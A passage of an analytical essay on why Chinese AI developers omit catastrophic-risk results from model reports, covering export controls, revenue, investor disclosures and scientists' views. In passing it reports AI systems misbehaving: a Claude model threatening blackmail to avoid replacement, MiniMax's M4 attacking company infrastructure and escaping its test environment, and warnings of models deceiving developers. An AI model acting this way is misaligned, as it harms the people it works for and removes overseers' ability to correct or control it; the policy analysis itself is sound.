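Outside testing also puts a silent developer at a disadvantage, because other people describe the danger. The House chairmen write in their foreword that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a less alarming conclusion, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. A developer that has published its own careful results is better placed to join that argument.

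### Companies that advertise hacking skills

Zhipu is evidence against the claim that US pressure keeps companies quiet, because it is on the Entity List and still discloses safety results more regularly than the other eight companies. Its announcement of GLM-5.3 went well beyond a cautious warning. Zhipu said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also reported that the model beat leading American ones on CyberGym, a test based on real security problems.

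The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Zhipu also published a score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. CAISI and its British partner used the same benchmark for Kimi K3. Zhipu therefore volunteered, in a product launch, almost exactly the kind of result a Chinese company would be expected to hide if US export-control scrutiny made silence safer.

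Zhipu may have had little left to lose because it was already on the list, and the third row of the table shows how that could work. But other companies publish similar information, such as the programming scores in DeepSeek's V4 report. A US official worried about cyberattacks can learn a lot from those scores, whatever the developer calls them.

MiniMax is a better test because it doesn't appear to be on the Entity List. In December 2026 it disclosed that M4 had attacked the company's own infrastructure, which outsiders could not have discovered by downloading the model. A company worried about Washington's reaction would have had more reason to hide this finding than any other. The restrictions on the public version may have made disclosing it feel safer.

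Moonshot was more reassuring when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training and did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). This is what one would expect from a company worried about restrictions, but it also shows that such a company can reduce the danger and say so instead of staying silent.

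### How much an admission matters

A defender of the account could still argue that a company's own admission is more damaging than any outside test. When Anthropic reports that a Chinese model is dangerous, Zhipu can point out that Anthropic is a competitor, but it can hardly dismiss its own report that way. An admission also shows that the company knew about the danger before it released the weights, which makes the release look reckless.

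Export-control scrutiny plausibly makes silence safer, which is why the second row of the table still includes half a percentage point of added risk. But admitting what a model can do seems to have mattered less than releasing it without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues complained that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They didn't object to the company's openness about the model's abilities, though that openness didn't spare it their criticism.

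Silence about safety can even help the people who want restrictions. In early 2025, three analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged President Trump to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress had passed to deal with TikTok. Their paper, *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, relied partly on Cisco's finding that R1 had blocked no harmful prompts, and added that the lack of guardrails gave other governments "an opening" to prohibit models that fail to take safety into account. DeepSeek hadn't yet published R1's safety appendix, so its critics could describe the model's safety using only other people's tests.

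A company that publishes nothing therefore also takes a risk. In the decision rule, silence can raise p₀, and good evidence of safeguards can lower p₁, so whether publishing helps or hurts depends on what the company has to report. A dangerous model might be worth discussing in public if its protections are strong, but if they are weak, the company has good reason to stay quiet or to fix them first.

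Some proposals would make silence even less useful. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argued in August that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. If officials routinely test every important model, a developer's silence will barely delay them.

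### Silence aimed at Beijing

Chinese developers also have to consider their own government's export controls. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the draft refers to possible attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

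If the final rules treat downloadable weights as an export, a developer that says its open model writes malware may be admitting to a violation. That would give it a good reason to keep quiet even if no American official ever read its reports. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would give companies another reason not to publicize how capable their models are.

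The draft is too recent to explain DeepSeek's V4 report of April 2026 or any of the hundreds of earlier releases, but it may help explain what companies did afterwards. Moonshot announced its cuts to Kimi's cyber skills about a week after the proposal. MiniMax reserved M4's restricted capabilities for research institutions inside China, as a company might if it expected to need permission to export them. Both decisions would also make sense for a company worried about Washington, so they can't show which government mattered more.

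### Evidence of motive

No Chinese developer has said, in a public statement, interview or leaked instruction, that it left catastrophic risk out of a model report for fear of US restrictions. The only support for this explanation is inference from the companies' incentives and the timing of their publications.

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from commentators. Sarah Sun said that Chinese companies fear trouble with regulators, but she wasn't referring specifically to American ones. An expert whom Ma quotes in the *Global Times* objected to people using a "security" narrative to justify technology blockades. The Chinese editors who introduced the 72-hour proposal went further, telling readers that Americans ultimately use such security threats to lobby for suppressing China. Developers may well share this view. If they do, they would expect Washington to use an honest report against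 them, which is all this explanation requires.

The timing of DeepSeek's publications offers some support for the idea that US scrutiny encourages silence. DeepSeek published R1's long safety appendix on 17 September 2025. CAISI's critical evaluation came out 13 days later, followed by the distillation accusations and, on 16 April 2026, a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". DeepSeek launched V4 that month, and its report had no safety section. After publishing its results and then seeing American pressure increase, DeepSeek might well have decided to say less.

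DeepSeek's later actions fit this explanation less well, because it disclosed more as American pressure grew after April. The test of V4 Pro that it commissioned from Concordia AI appeared in November, a month after the federal ban on DeepSeek's technology, and its policy on systemic risk followed in December.

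## Is the omission a commercial choice?

A Chinese developer might leave catastrophic risk out of a model report even if it had nothing to fear from Washington or Beijing, because nobody who pays the company wants to read about it. On this account, testing a model for biological weapons risk would cost money, perhaps delay the launch, and bring in no sales.

### How the companies earn money

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. Zhipu mainly sells models that it installs on customers' own servers. These sales brought in 533.9 million yuan in 2025, compared with 190.4 million from cloud services, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. The total was about $105 million, and Zhipu's net loss was more than six times that. Many of the same models are free to download, so these customers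 are presumably paying for installation, tailoring and support.

MiniMax, by contrast, got 67% of its $79 million revenue from consumer apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI and the companion app Talkie, and the rest from businesses and developers, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73% of revenue. The company spent $253 million on research and development, more than three times its revenue.

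A January 2026 Stockopedia column blamed such losses on research costs, price wars with richer competitors and immature business models. Meinhardt and colleagues doubted whether the ways of making money from open weights would last. Companies that are losing money depend on investors and have to spend carefully on anything that doesn't attract customers.

Chinese developers compete on quality as well as price. By March 2026 Zhipu was charging 83% more for cloud API access to its models than in December, and demand grew faster after the increase, according to the earnings call notes in Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs less than the leading American models but more than earlier Chinese open ones. Customers will evidently pay more for a better model, but these prices don't show whether they would pay more for a safer one.

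### Release pace and launch claims

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December, according to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026). By the end of March it had added GLM-5, a Turbo version for AI agents and GLM-5.1, as Dolphin Research noted, and by November it had reached GLM-5.4. MiniMax updated three language models in the last quarter of 2025 and released another, M2.5, in February. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases for all nine companies, which works out at almost three a week, although many were variants.

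At this pace, a newer model could easily replace the one being tested before a three-month biology evaluation finished. But a company only has to design the evaluation once and can then rerun it on each new version, so the pace is a better excuse for missing the first evaluation than later ones. It doesn't excuse leaving out a public refusal benchmark, which already exists.

MiniMax's description of M2.5 is a good example of what these companies advertise. The company tells shareholders that the model set a record on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worked 37% more efficiently than its predecessor. Running it for an hour at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second costs a dollar. MiniMax adds that $10,000 would keep four agents running for a year, though at a dollar an hour each they would cost about $35,000.

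MiniMax also defines the value of an AI platform company as "Intelligence Density x Token Throughput", which does not include safety. The definition comes from a summary for shareholders, so the absence of safety results there is weaker evidence than their absence from a model report, but the summary does show what MiniMax thinks will impress investors.

### What customers ask for

Direct evidence about customers is scarce, and most of it comes from which models they have adopted. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability evaluation of R1, and this plainly didn't put many people off.

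When MiniMax applied to list its shares, it told investors that customers increasingly wanted models that suited their industry, ran quickly and cheaply, and could carry out tasks with little supervision. Customers also wanted stronger privacy, security and data governance to satisfy regulators and their own controls. MiniMax said these demands were pushing leading companies to invest in alignment and safety features. Customers may well want a safer product, then, but MiniMax didn't say they wanted a report on catastrophic risk.

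Customers might have little economic reason to ask about catastrophic risk. A bank that installs GLM on its servers suffers if the model leaks account details or gives bad advice. If a stranger downloads the same weights and attacks a power grid, the bank suffers no more than anyone else, and it can't prevent the attack by buying another model. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Content failures are different because an offensive or dangerous answer can reach the customer's own staff and users.

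Zhipu's installed models offer a way to check this. The company counts the revenue once a customer has accepted the system, so a bank or ministry that cared about catastrophic risk could refuse to accept it without a report on that risk. The contracts and acceptance tests would show whether any customer has done so, but they aren't public.

Companies respond when a powerful business partner objects. Apple removed MiniMax's Talkie app from its App Store in some countries in December 2024, and MiniMax says Apple gave no reason. MiniMax changed some of the app's features to improve risk management, and an updated version was back in the store about two months later. A large cloud provider that insisted on dangerous-capability evaluations might have a similar effect.

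Some customers may prefer models with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria said people were annoyed by the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a powerful Chinese model without such safeguards could be good publicity for China if it caused no major incident.

### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately explained why companies might volunteer even unflattering information. Both papers assume that buyers know every seller has information about its product, and that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers then treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers disclose.

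Suppose five companies have tested their models for safety and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If all five companies stay silent, buyers pay each of them the average, 60, so the companies that scored 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The other three now average 40, which gives the company that scored 60 a reason to publish. The average then falls to 30, so the company that scored 40 publishes too, and only the company that scored 20 has nothing to gain from publishing.

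Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this process can stop early. Buyers may not know whether a silent company has any result to report. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each level of safety, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average is 60. The tested companies with 20 and 40 can hide among them. Buyers then value a silent company at

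(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7 ≈ 51.4

The company with 60 still publishes, but the company with 40 would lose 11.4 by publishing. Seven of the ten companies publish nothing, and buyers can't tell which two of them are hiding something. The table also includes a case in which testing is even rarer.

| Companies with a test result | Silent companies | Price for a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 20 |
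| 5 of 10 | 7 | 51.4 |
| 5 of 50 | 47 | 58.7 |

In the last row, a company that stays silent ends up barely one point below the overall average of 60. Chinese model releases probably resemble this row most closely. If DeepSeek did test privately for self-replication and hacking in 2025, as the *South China Morning Post* reported, most customers had no way of knowing that V4 might have similar unpublished results, so they couldn't infer anything from the omission in V4's report.

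Dye's argument doesn't explain why so few companies have a good result to publish. An untested company in the last row receives 58.7. If it ran the test, it would publish a score of 60, 80 or 100 and hide a 20 or a 40, so it could expect about 71.5 on average. The test is worth nearly 13 points, so the company should run it unless it costs more. But if buyers give safety only a tenth as much weight, the test is worth 1.3 points, and if they don't care about safety at all, it is worth nothing. Widespread silence therefore suggests expensive tests or indifferent buyers more than hundreds of hidden bad results.

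Real model releases differ from the example in two ways. First, outsiders can test open weights themselves, so customers don't have to rely on the developer. Second, readers can disagree about whether a result is good news. When Zhipu advertised GLM-5.3's skill at finding vulnerabilities, a security team might have seen a useful tool and an official a weapon. Companies can be expected to publish such a result when they care more about the readers who will welcome it.

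### Safety reports as advertising

Some Chinese commentators think American companies publish their models' dangers as marketing. The technology outlet LeiTech argued in July 2026 that the public now takes a frightening safety report as proof that a model is capable. Its main example is Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which a Claude model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic published the result when it launched Claude Opus 4, and the story attracted far more attention than a better benchmark score would have.

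LeiTech compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a benchmark that smartphone makers learned to game. It also complains that AI companies write at length about models that blackmail people and neglect everyday harms, such as criminals cloning a relative's voice to steal an old person's savings. Sarah Sun makes a milder version of the argument when she remarks that risk assessments help American companies raise money. Brokers' descriptions of the companies offer some support. KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026) lists AI safety, alongside reasoning and code, among the things Anthropic is famous for.

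The timing is weaker evidence than LeiTech suggests. People deciding whether to use a model need its safety report at launch, so a company that cared only about safety would publish on the same day. An accurate finding can also be good publicity. And reporting that a model tends to blackmail people is unlikely to help sell it to a bank. LeiTech is also unreliable on details. It writes that Meta launched Llama 4 in June 2025 without a safety report, but Meta's April model card described its safety tests.

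The argument also creates a problem for the commercial account, because if a model's dangers help to sell it, Chinese companies should be advertising them as well. One answer is that for most of this period they had little to boast about. Customers would have learned from a report on Kimi K3's hacking skills that they could get a more capable model elsewhere. Zhipu and MiniMax publicised their models' hacking abilities in August and December 2026, once the results were impressive. LeiTech's theory explains that timing rather well, which is a reason not to treat either announcement as proof that the company had become more worried about catastrophic risk.

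LeiTech also observes that ordinary users are suspicious of a large AI company that publishes no safety report, much as they are of a phone maker that refuses to run the AnTuTu benchmark. This is an everyday version of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. It may well apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because people expect a report from them. Few people expect one from StepFun, so its silence attracts little attention.

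### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Investors have more power over a company than readers of its model report do, because they can sue over a misleading prospectus. In Hong Kong, a company selling shares should disclose its material AI risks. Lung and Yeung (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, list safety as a possible topic, along with cybersecurity, competition and ownership of intellectual property. If Chinese companies discuss catastrophic risk when readers have enough power over them, their listing documents should mention it.

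MiniMax warned investors that advanced models might pursue goals that conflict with the interests of users or society. It said the models could also develop unexpected abilities, such as strategic planning or deception, and that competition might make these dangers worse. This is a reasonable description of misalignment, and it came about a year before MiniMax disclosed that M4 had escaped from its test environment.

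MiniMax said less about catastrophic misuse. Its AI safety warning covers deepfakes, disinformation, phishing and attacks that bypass security measures, but doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons or the possibility that people might become unable to stop a model. The consequences it describes are mostly for MiniMax, such as a damaged reputation, regulatory scrutiny and lost trust. The company was much more precise about a copyright lawsuit from Disney and other film studios, which it said could cost up to $75 million.

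Zhipu said less about these dangers in its prospectus. It warned that other people might misuse AI, that biased applications could damage public confidence, and that individuals might sue over privacy. Its warning about misuse didn't mention weapons, deception or loss of control. Zhipu wrote in far more detail about its place on the Entity List, which barred American investors from the offering.

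| Subject | MiniMax's warning to investors | Zhipu's warning to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unlawful content | Yes, in detail | Misuse and bias, in general terms |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes, as a source of breaches | Not in its warning about AI misuse |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Not in its warning about AI safety | Not in its warning about AI misuse |
| Misaligned goals or deception | Yes | Not in its warning about AI misuse |
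| People unable to stop a model | Not in its warning about AI safety | Not in its warning about AI misuse |

Both companies listed under the same chapter of the exchange's rules, so those rules don't explain the difference. MiniMax's warning shows that a Chinese developer could describe misalignment in public when it had a legal reason to. It doesn't show that MiniMax had tested a model for deception, because lawyers write risk factors to cover anything an investor might later complain about.

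The companies' first annual disclosures after listing were again mostly about subjects other than AI safety. MiniMax identified 24 issues that matter to its long-term business, including waste management, responsible marketing and customer service. None is called "AI safety", though "product responsibility" could include it.

Zhipu's 22 topics include "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security". Under that heading, the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* describes a mechanism for refusing to answer and a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, fifty times the minimum in the Chinese content standard. An ethics committee reviews models before development and launch, a "Blue Team" attacks the system to find weaknesses, and the people who label training data follow rules that reflect core socialist values. Zhipu also has an international certificate for how it manages AI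 systems. The report describes in detail how the company controls output, but gives investors almost no information about what its models could help someone do.

Investors don't seem to have minded the omission. Dolphin Research wrote in spring 2026 that the market was ignoring Zhipu's losses and watching the intelligence of its models and the number of tokens customers used. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) similarly lists open-source presence, performance and cost-effectiveness as what attracts international investors to Chinese developers. In July Zhipu tried to raise about $4 billion by selling new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That was roughly fourteen times its listing price six months earlier.

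### Whether disclosure follows demand

If the omission is a commercial choice, developers should publish more when customers or investors want it. Mistral published its refusal rates for cyber requests while selling Large 4 to security teams, which fits this prediction. MiniMax's warning about misalignment also fits.

Overseas sales are a harder test of the account. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad in 2025, while Zhipu concentrated on Chinese enterprises. If foreign customers demanded catastrophic-risk reports, MiniMax should have published more than Zhipu, but Zhipu has disclosed safety results more regularly. The most likely explanation is that foreign customers rarely ask for such reports. Many of MiniMax's customers make videos or chat with an AI companion, and have no obvious use for a biology evaluation. This supports the account's claim about customers, but doesn't explain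 why Zhipu has disclosed more.

If the omission is a commercial choice, Western companies with the same kind of business should also say as little about catastrophic risk. Mistral mostly fit this pattern until Large 4. Cohere is a counterexample because it published a frontier safety framework. However, a framework costs much less than a programme of tests, so a company might publish one for its reputation even if few customers ask for it.

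Commercial and regulatory motives are hard to separate. After talking with Chinese AI researchers, ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger thought they would make models "exactly as safe as is required by law" and no safer, because they were short of computing power. This is one visitor's impression, but if it is right, the law sets the minimum and commercial pressure explains why companies stop there.

Customer indifference is a weaker explanation for omissions that save almost no money. If a company already has content-safety scores, even slight interest from customers should make publishing them worthwhile. Indifference explains why a company might not bother, but a poor score is a stronger reason to leave it out. A company whose model refuses far fewer malicious requests than competing models, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in Mistral's comparison, has a commercial reason to keep its score private, and customers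 who see so few safety scores are unlikely to notice that one is missing.

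## Do Chinese developers think the risks are small or distant?

A developer may leave catastrophic risk out of its reports because it thinks there is little risk to report. A manager who regards AI-assisted bioweapons as science fiction won't pay for a biology test, whatever officials or customers think. Outsiders can't easily check what developers believe, and they can't tell from a report that skips the subject why it was left out. The available evidence is what Chinese scientists and developers have said, and whether the developers' actions match their statements.

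### Three beliefs that lead to silence

Some developers may think catastrophic risks are not real, or are too distant for today's models to affect. Others may accept that the risks are real but think their own models are too far behind the American frontier to add to them. Still others may think releasing weights openly makes the world safer, because more people can study the model and prepare defences. Any of these beliefs could lead a developer to leave catastrophic risk out of its model reports, but each should also affect what else the developer does.

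| Belief | What the developer should also do | What should change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are unreal or distant | Run no tests for them, even privately | A serious incident or a convincing demonstration |
| The risks are real, but our models add little | Check how far behind its models are | Catching up with the frontier |
| The risks are real, but openness reduces them | Publish test results along with the weights | Evidence that attackers gain more than defenders |

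Belief in openness is the weakest explanation for developers' silence about catastrophic risk, because a company that releases weights so that outsiders can find flaws should be glad to publish the flaws it has already found.

### What Chinese scientists say

SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 texts by Chinese scientists, legal scholars and officials, dated from 2023 to September 2026. Technical scientists discussed frontier risk or loss of control in 86% of their texts, compared with 22% for legal scholars and 23% for serving officials. Of the 42 texts by technical authors, 22 made further development conditional on safety. If the 86% refers to the same 42 texts, about 36 discussed these risks, and at least 14 did so without setting that condition.

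These figures depend heavily on how the texts were chosen. The 102 texts can only be a small part of nearly four years of Chinese writing on AI, and a scientist who writes about AI policy is probably more worried than one who publishes only on model training. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI scientists, and 100 of them fear losing control of AI. If 50 of the worried scientists and nine of the other 900 each write a policy essay, a reviewer who collects all 59 essays will find concern in 85% of them, close to the figure SemiAnalysis found, even though 90% of the scientists in this example aren't worried.

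The difference between the groups is better evidence than the 86% itself. It is too large to be chance, though it may partly reflect what each group was writing about. An official explaining an industrial policy has less reason to mention AI escaping human control than a computer scientist writing about safety. If the gap reflects a real difference in views, it matters for developers because the people who write and enforce their rules raise these dangers least.

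*Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance*, an April 2026 editorial in *National Science Review*, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outperform people at virtually any task, would very likely arrive within five to ten years (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Huang Tiejun is affiliated with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops models itself. He wrote the editorial with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the computer scientist Jiang Yugang and the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming.

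The editorial also describes Chinese companies as mainly interested in commercial and scientific applications, while Silicon Valley races towards AGI. A company that sees itself this way could easily conclude that loss of control is an American problem. Zeng and colleagues call the contrast "superficial", because AGI will enter every application once it exists. They also call it "an illusion" to think that safety could depend solely on developers' self-control. They want China to build safeguards without waiting for other countries, as they say it did with carbon emissions.

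Several of the same people have issued joint warnings with Western scientists through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A statement from Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its own developers. Another, from Shanghai in July 2025, warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. It asked developers to test their models internally and have outsiders evaluate them before deployment. Most Chinese model reports leave out similar tests and evaluations.

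MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more such statements. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. It wants to show that China would cooperate, so it had no reason to include sceptics. Its memo quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. It also quotes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, warning in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

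A long list of quotations can come from quite a small circle, because Zeng, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan appear repeatedly in this literature and all three help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. Zeng and Xue also spoke at a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington in late April 2026. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) described the event as a joint warning about existential risk.

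But these scientists are hardly dissidents. In February 2026 a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry". A Chinese manager who wanted to raise the risk of losing control of AI could cite respected scientists and state media.

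Other prominent scientists doubt that today's models are leading towards AGI at all. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to head the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models imitate speech without understanding the world, as a parrot does. He prefers systems that learn to solve many tasks from little data. Someone who agrees with Zhu may see little point in testing a chatbot for loss of control. Zhu has nonetheless urged the Chinese government to pursue AGI with the same determination as its nuclear and satellite programmes of the 1960s. His scepticism about language models also doesn't apply to misuse, because a criminal can misuse a model whether or not it understands the world.

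A good survey would show which of these scientists is more typical, but surveys of Chinese AI researchers are scarce. The best-known comparison dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 352 who replied included many from Asia, who gave even odds of this happening within about 30 years, while North Americans gave even odds of it within 74 years.

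Grace's team grouped people by where they earned their first degree, so some of the Asian respondents were probably working in the United States. The question was about capability, not danger. But the result is evidence that Chinese-trained researchers do not think powerful AI is unusually distant. No one appears to have surveyed the managers who decide what goes into a Chinese model report.

### What founders and staff say

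Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, has said more on this question than most developers. In July 2026, Tang told employees in an internal letter that Zhipu would prioritize AGI research over short-term commercial work. TechNode (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, listed the plan's four technical priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". Tang also named mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal workings, as a major direction for safety research.

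A founder who plans to build self-training systems and lists safety alongside them presumably thinks such systems could go wrong. But the letter only describes Zhipu's planned work and includes no promise to publish any of it.

Tang also believes in openness. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Bloomberg reviewed an internal memo, apparently the same letter, in which Tang wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The usual argument is that many independent people find flaws faster than a small team. When the US government restricted an American frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts made a similar case in an open letter. They expected that attackers would get capable models anyway and that defenders would be the ones locked out.

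The objection is that attackers get the weights too, and the developer can't take them back. The Next Web found "no clean empirical answer yet" about which risk is larger, and noted that Zhipu's models had spread worldwide because they were free. Tang may believe the argument, but Zhipu would have good reason to make it either way.

Alibaba's policy lead, Fu Hongyu, seems uncertain about the risks. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026) quotes him telling a conference at the University of Hong Kong in April that "we do not know what is going on and where the technology is going", which he called "common ignorance". A company that thinks this way might see no sense in publishing risk estimates it doesn't trust. It could equally decide to run more dangerous-capability evaluations, since they are one way to learn more.

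Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave two long interviews to a Chinese business outlet in 2023 and 2024 and has said very little in public since. In the second, Liang described open source as more a matter of culture than of business and didn't present it as a safety measure. Liang's near-silence could reflect disbelief in the risks, caution or shyness, so it isn't useful evidence of what Liang thinks.

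Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was worried about AI's effect on society, mainly because AI could take most people's jobs. In December 2026, DeepSeek wrote in its policy summary that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, 每日经济新闻 reported. 刘 opened an article on the policy by remarking that DeepSeek, too, had begun to pay attention to loss of control, so the concern looked new to at least one Chinese business reporter. The policy doesn't show what anyone at DeepSeek thought in April, when the company released V4 without safety results.

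### A DeepSeek engineer's fear of concentrated power

On 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, its researcher Liu Shengyu published an essay on a personal blog about living with AI that surpasses human abilities. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) includes translated excerpts. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently, and expects AI to match or surpass that work within six months to a year. Liu argues that stopping would be pointless because other companies would carry on and end the same career anyway.

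Liu thinks AI could either make everyone much better off or leave a few companies in control of most resources and the best AI, while everyone else has to make do with weak AI. Liu particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems, and compares that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu proposes making powerful AI cheap and open as the remedy, and gives this as the reason for having stayed at DeepSeek.

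Anyone who makes that comparison thinks AI can do harm. But the danger Liu describes is a company keeping the technology to itself, while evaluations for biological weapons or cyberattacks address what happens when everyone has it. By Liu's reasoning, a safety test that delays an open release could make the more important danger worse. A developer could therefore take AI extremely seriously and still consider the usual chapter on catastrophic risk irrelevant, or even harmful.

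One engineer's essay isn't company policy, and Liu's job doesn't involve testing models for danger. Still, an engineer who admits that their own skills will soon be obsolete is more likely to be sincere than a founder writing a memo. Zhang reports that the essay received friendly coverage in several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned *Yicai*, and overwhelming support on the sites where Chinese technologists gather. DeepSeek did not endorse the essay, but as of 18 September it had not asked Liu to take it down.

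Some of Liu's readers went further and dismissed warnings about major AI risks from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as tired alarmism. Amodei also supports export controls against China, and many Chinese technologists have come to think that hostility to China drives the whole American safety debate. They could therefore discount a sound argument because of who is making it. A Chinese engineer who shares that suspicion might see a chapter on catastrophic risk as a concession to the people trying to hold Chinese companies back.

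Some Chinese intellectuals share Liu's worry about who controls AI. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu analyses an essay from the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasts DeepSeek's rise with decades of dominance by "monopolistic" American technology companies. The newsletter's editor thought some of the comparisons were crude but considered the journal influential. Neither text shows how many developers share the worry.

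### The marginal-risk argument

The belief that a particular release adds little danger doesn't require anyone to deny the risks. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. What matters about a release is the harm it adds, not all the harm people could do with the model.
2. People who want to cause harm can already get a model that is at least as capable.
3. They can make that other model do what they want, despite its safeguards.
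4. The release therefore adds little danger.
5. A developer has no need to test for, or report on, a danger to which it adds little.

The first premise is sensible, since reprinting a chemistry textbook that contains dangerous facts changes very little if every library has a copy. The next two premises are easy to confuse, and the argument often fails there. The best closed models are more capable than Chinese open ones, but their developers can block customers, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations. The argument depends on how much help an attacker can actually get, which may be far less than the model could give.

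Suppose that the best closed model has a hacking ability of 100 on some scale, but an attacker can get only 40 out of it before the developer steps in. The best open-weight model so far scores 60, and a company is about to release one that scores 75. Measured against the closed frontier, the new model looks comfortably behind, by 25 points. For the attacker, though, the best available tool improves from 60 to 75. The added ability is

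max(0, c − b)

where c is what an attacker can get from the new model and b is the most the attacker could get without it. In this example, b is the 60 from the open model and not the closed model's 100.

DeepSeek's new policy accounts for this difference by comparing each candidate with both the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, ChinaTechNews reported. Moonshot used similar reasoning in October, when it said it didn't want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. At least two Chinese developers have therefore endorsed the marginal-risk argument in some form, though both only late in 2026.

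Another weakness of the argument is that when several companies use it, each one's reasoning may be fair, but nobody takes responsibility for the combined increase. If five developers take turns releasing open models, each eight points better than the last, the best open model's score rises from 60 to 100, yet every developer can truthfully say that it added only eight points. If two of them have equally good models, whichever releases second adds nothing by this measure.

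Even if a release adds very little, the last premise doesn't follow. The developer can't work out c − b without measuring c, so it has to test the model before relying on the argument. General benchmarks aren't enough, because a model that is behind at programming might be ahead at biology. Once a company has made the comparison, it can easily publish a reassuring result, as Concordia AI did when it placed V4 Pro below the best open models. That result is good evidence that the release added little. The marginal-risk argument can justify releasing a model, but it gives no reason to leave the comparison out of the report.

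### What happens as the lag shrinks

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely, even within 2026. At a summit in January, Tang Jie was the first to "pour cold water" on enthusiasm for Chinese open models, warning that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. By June, Tang had told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

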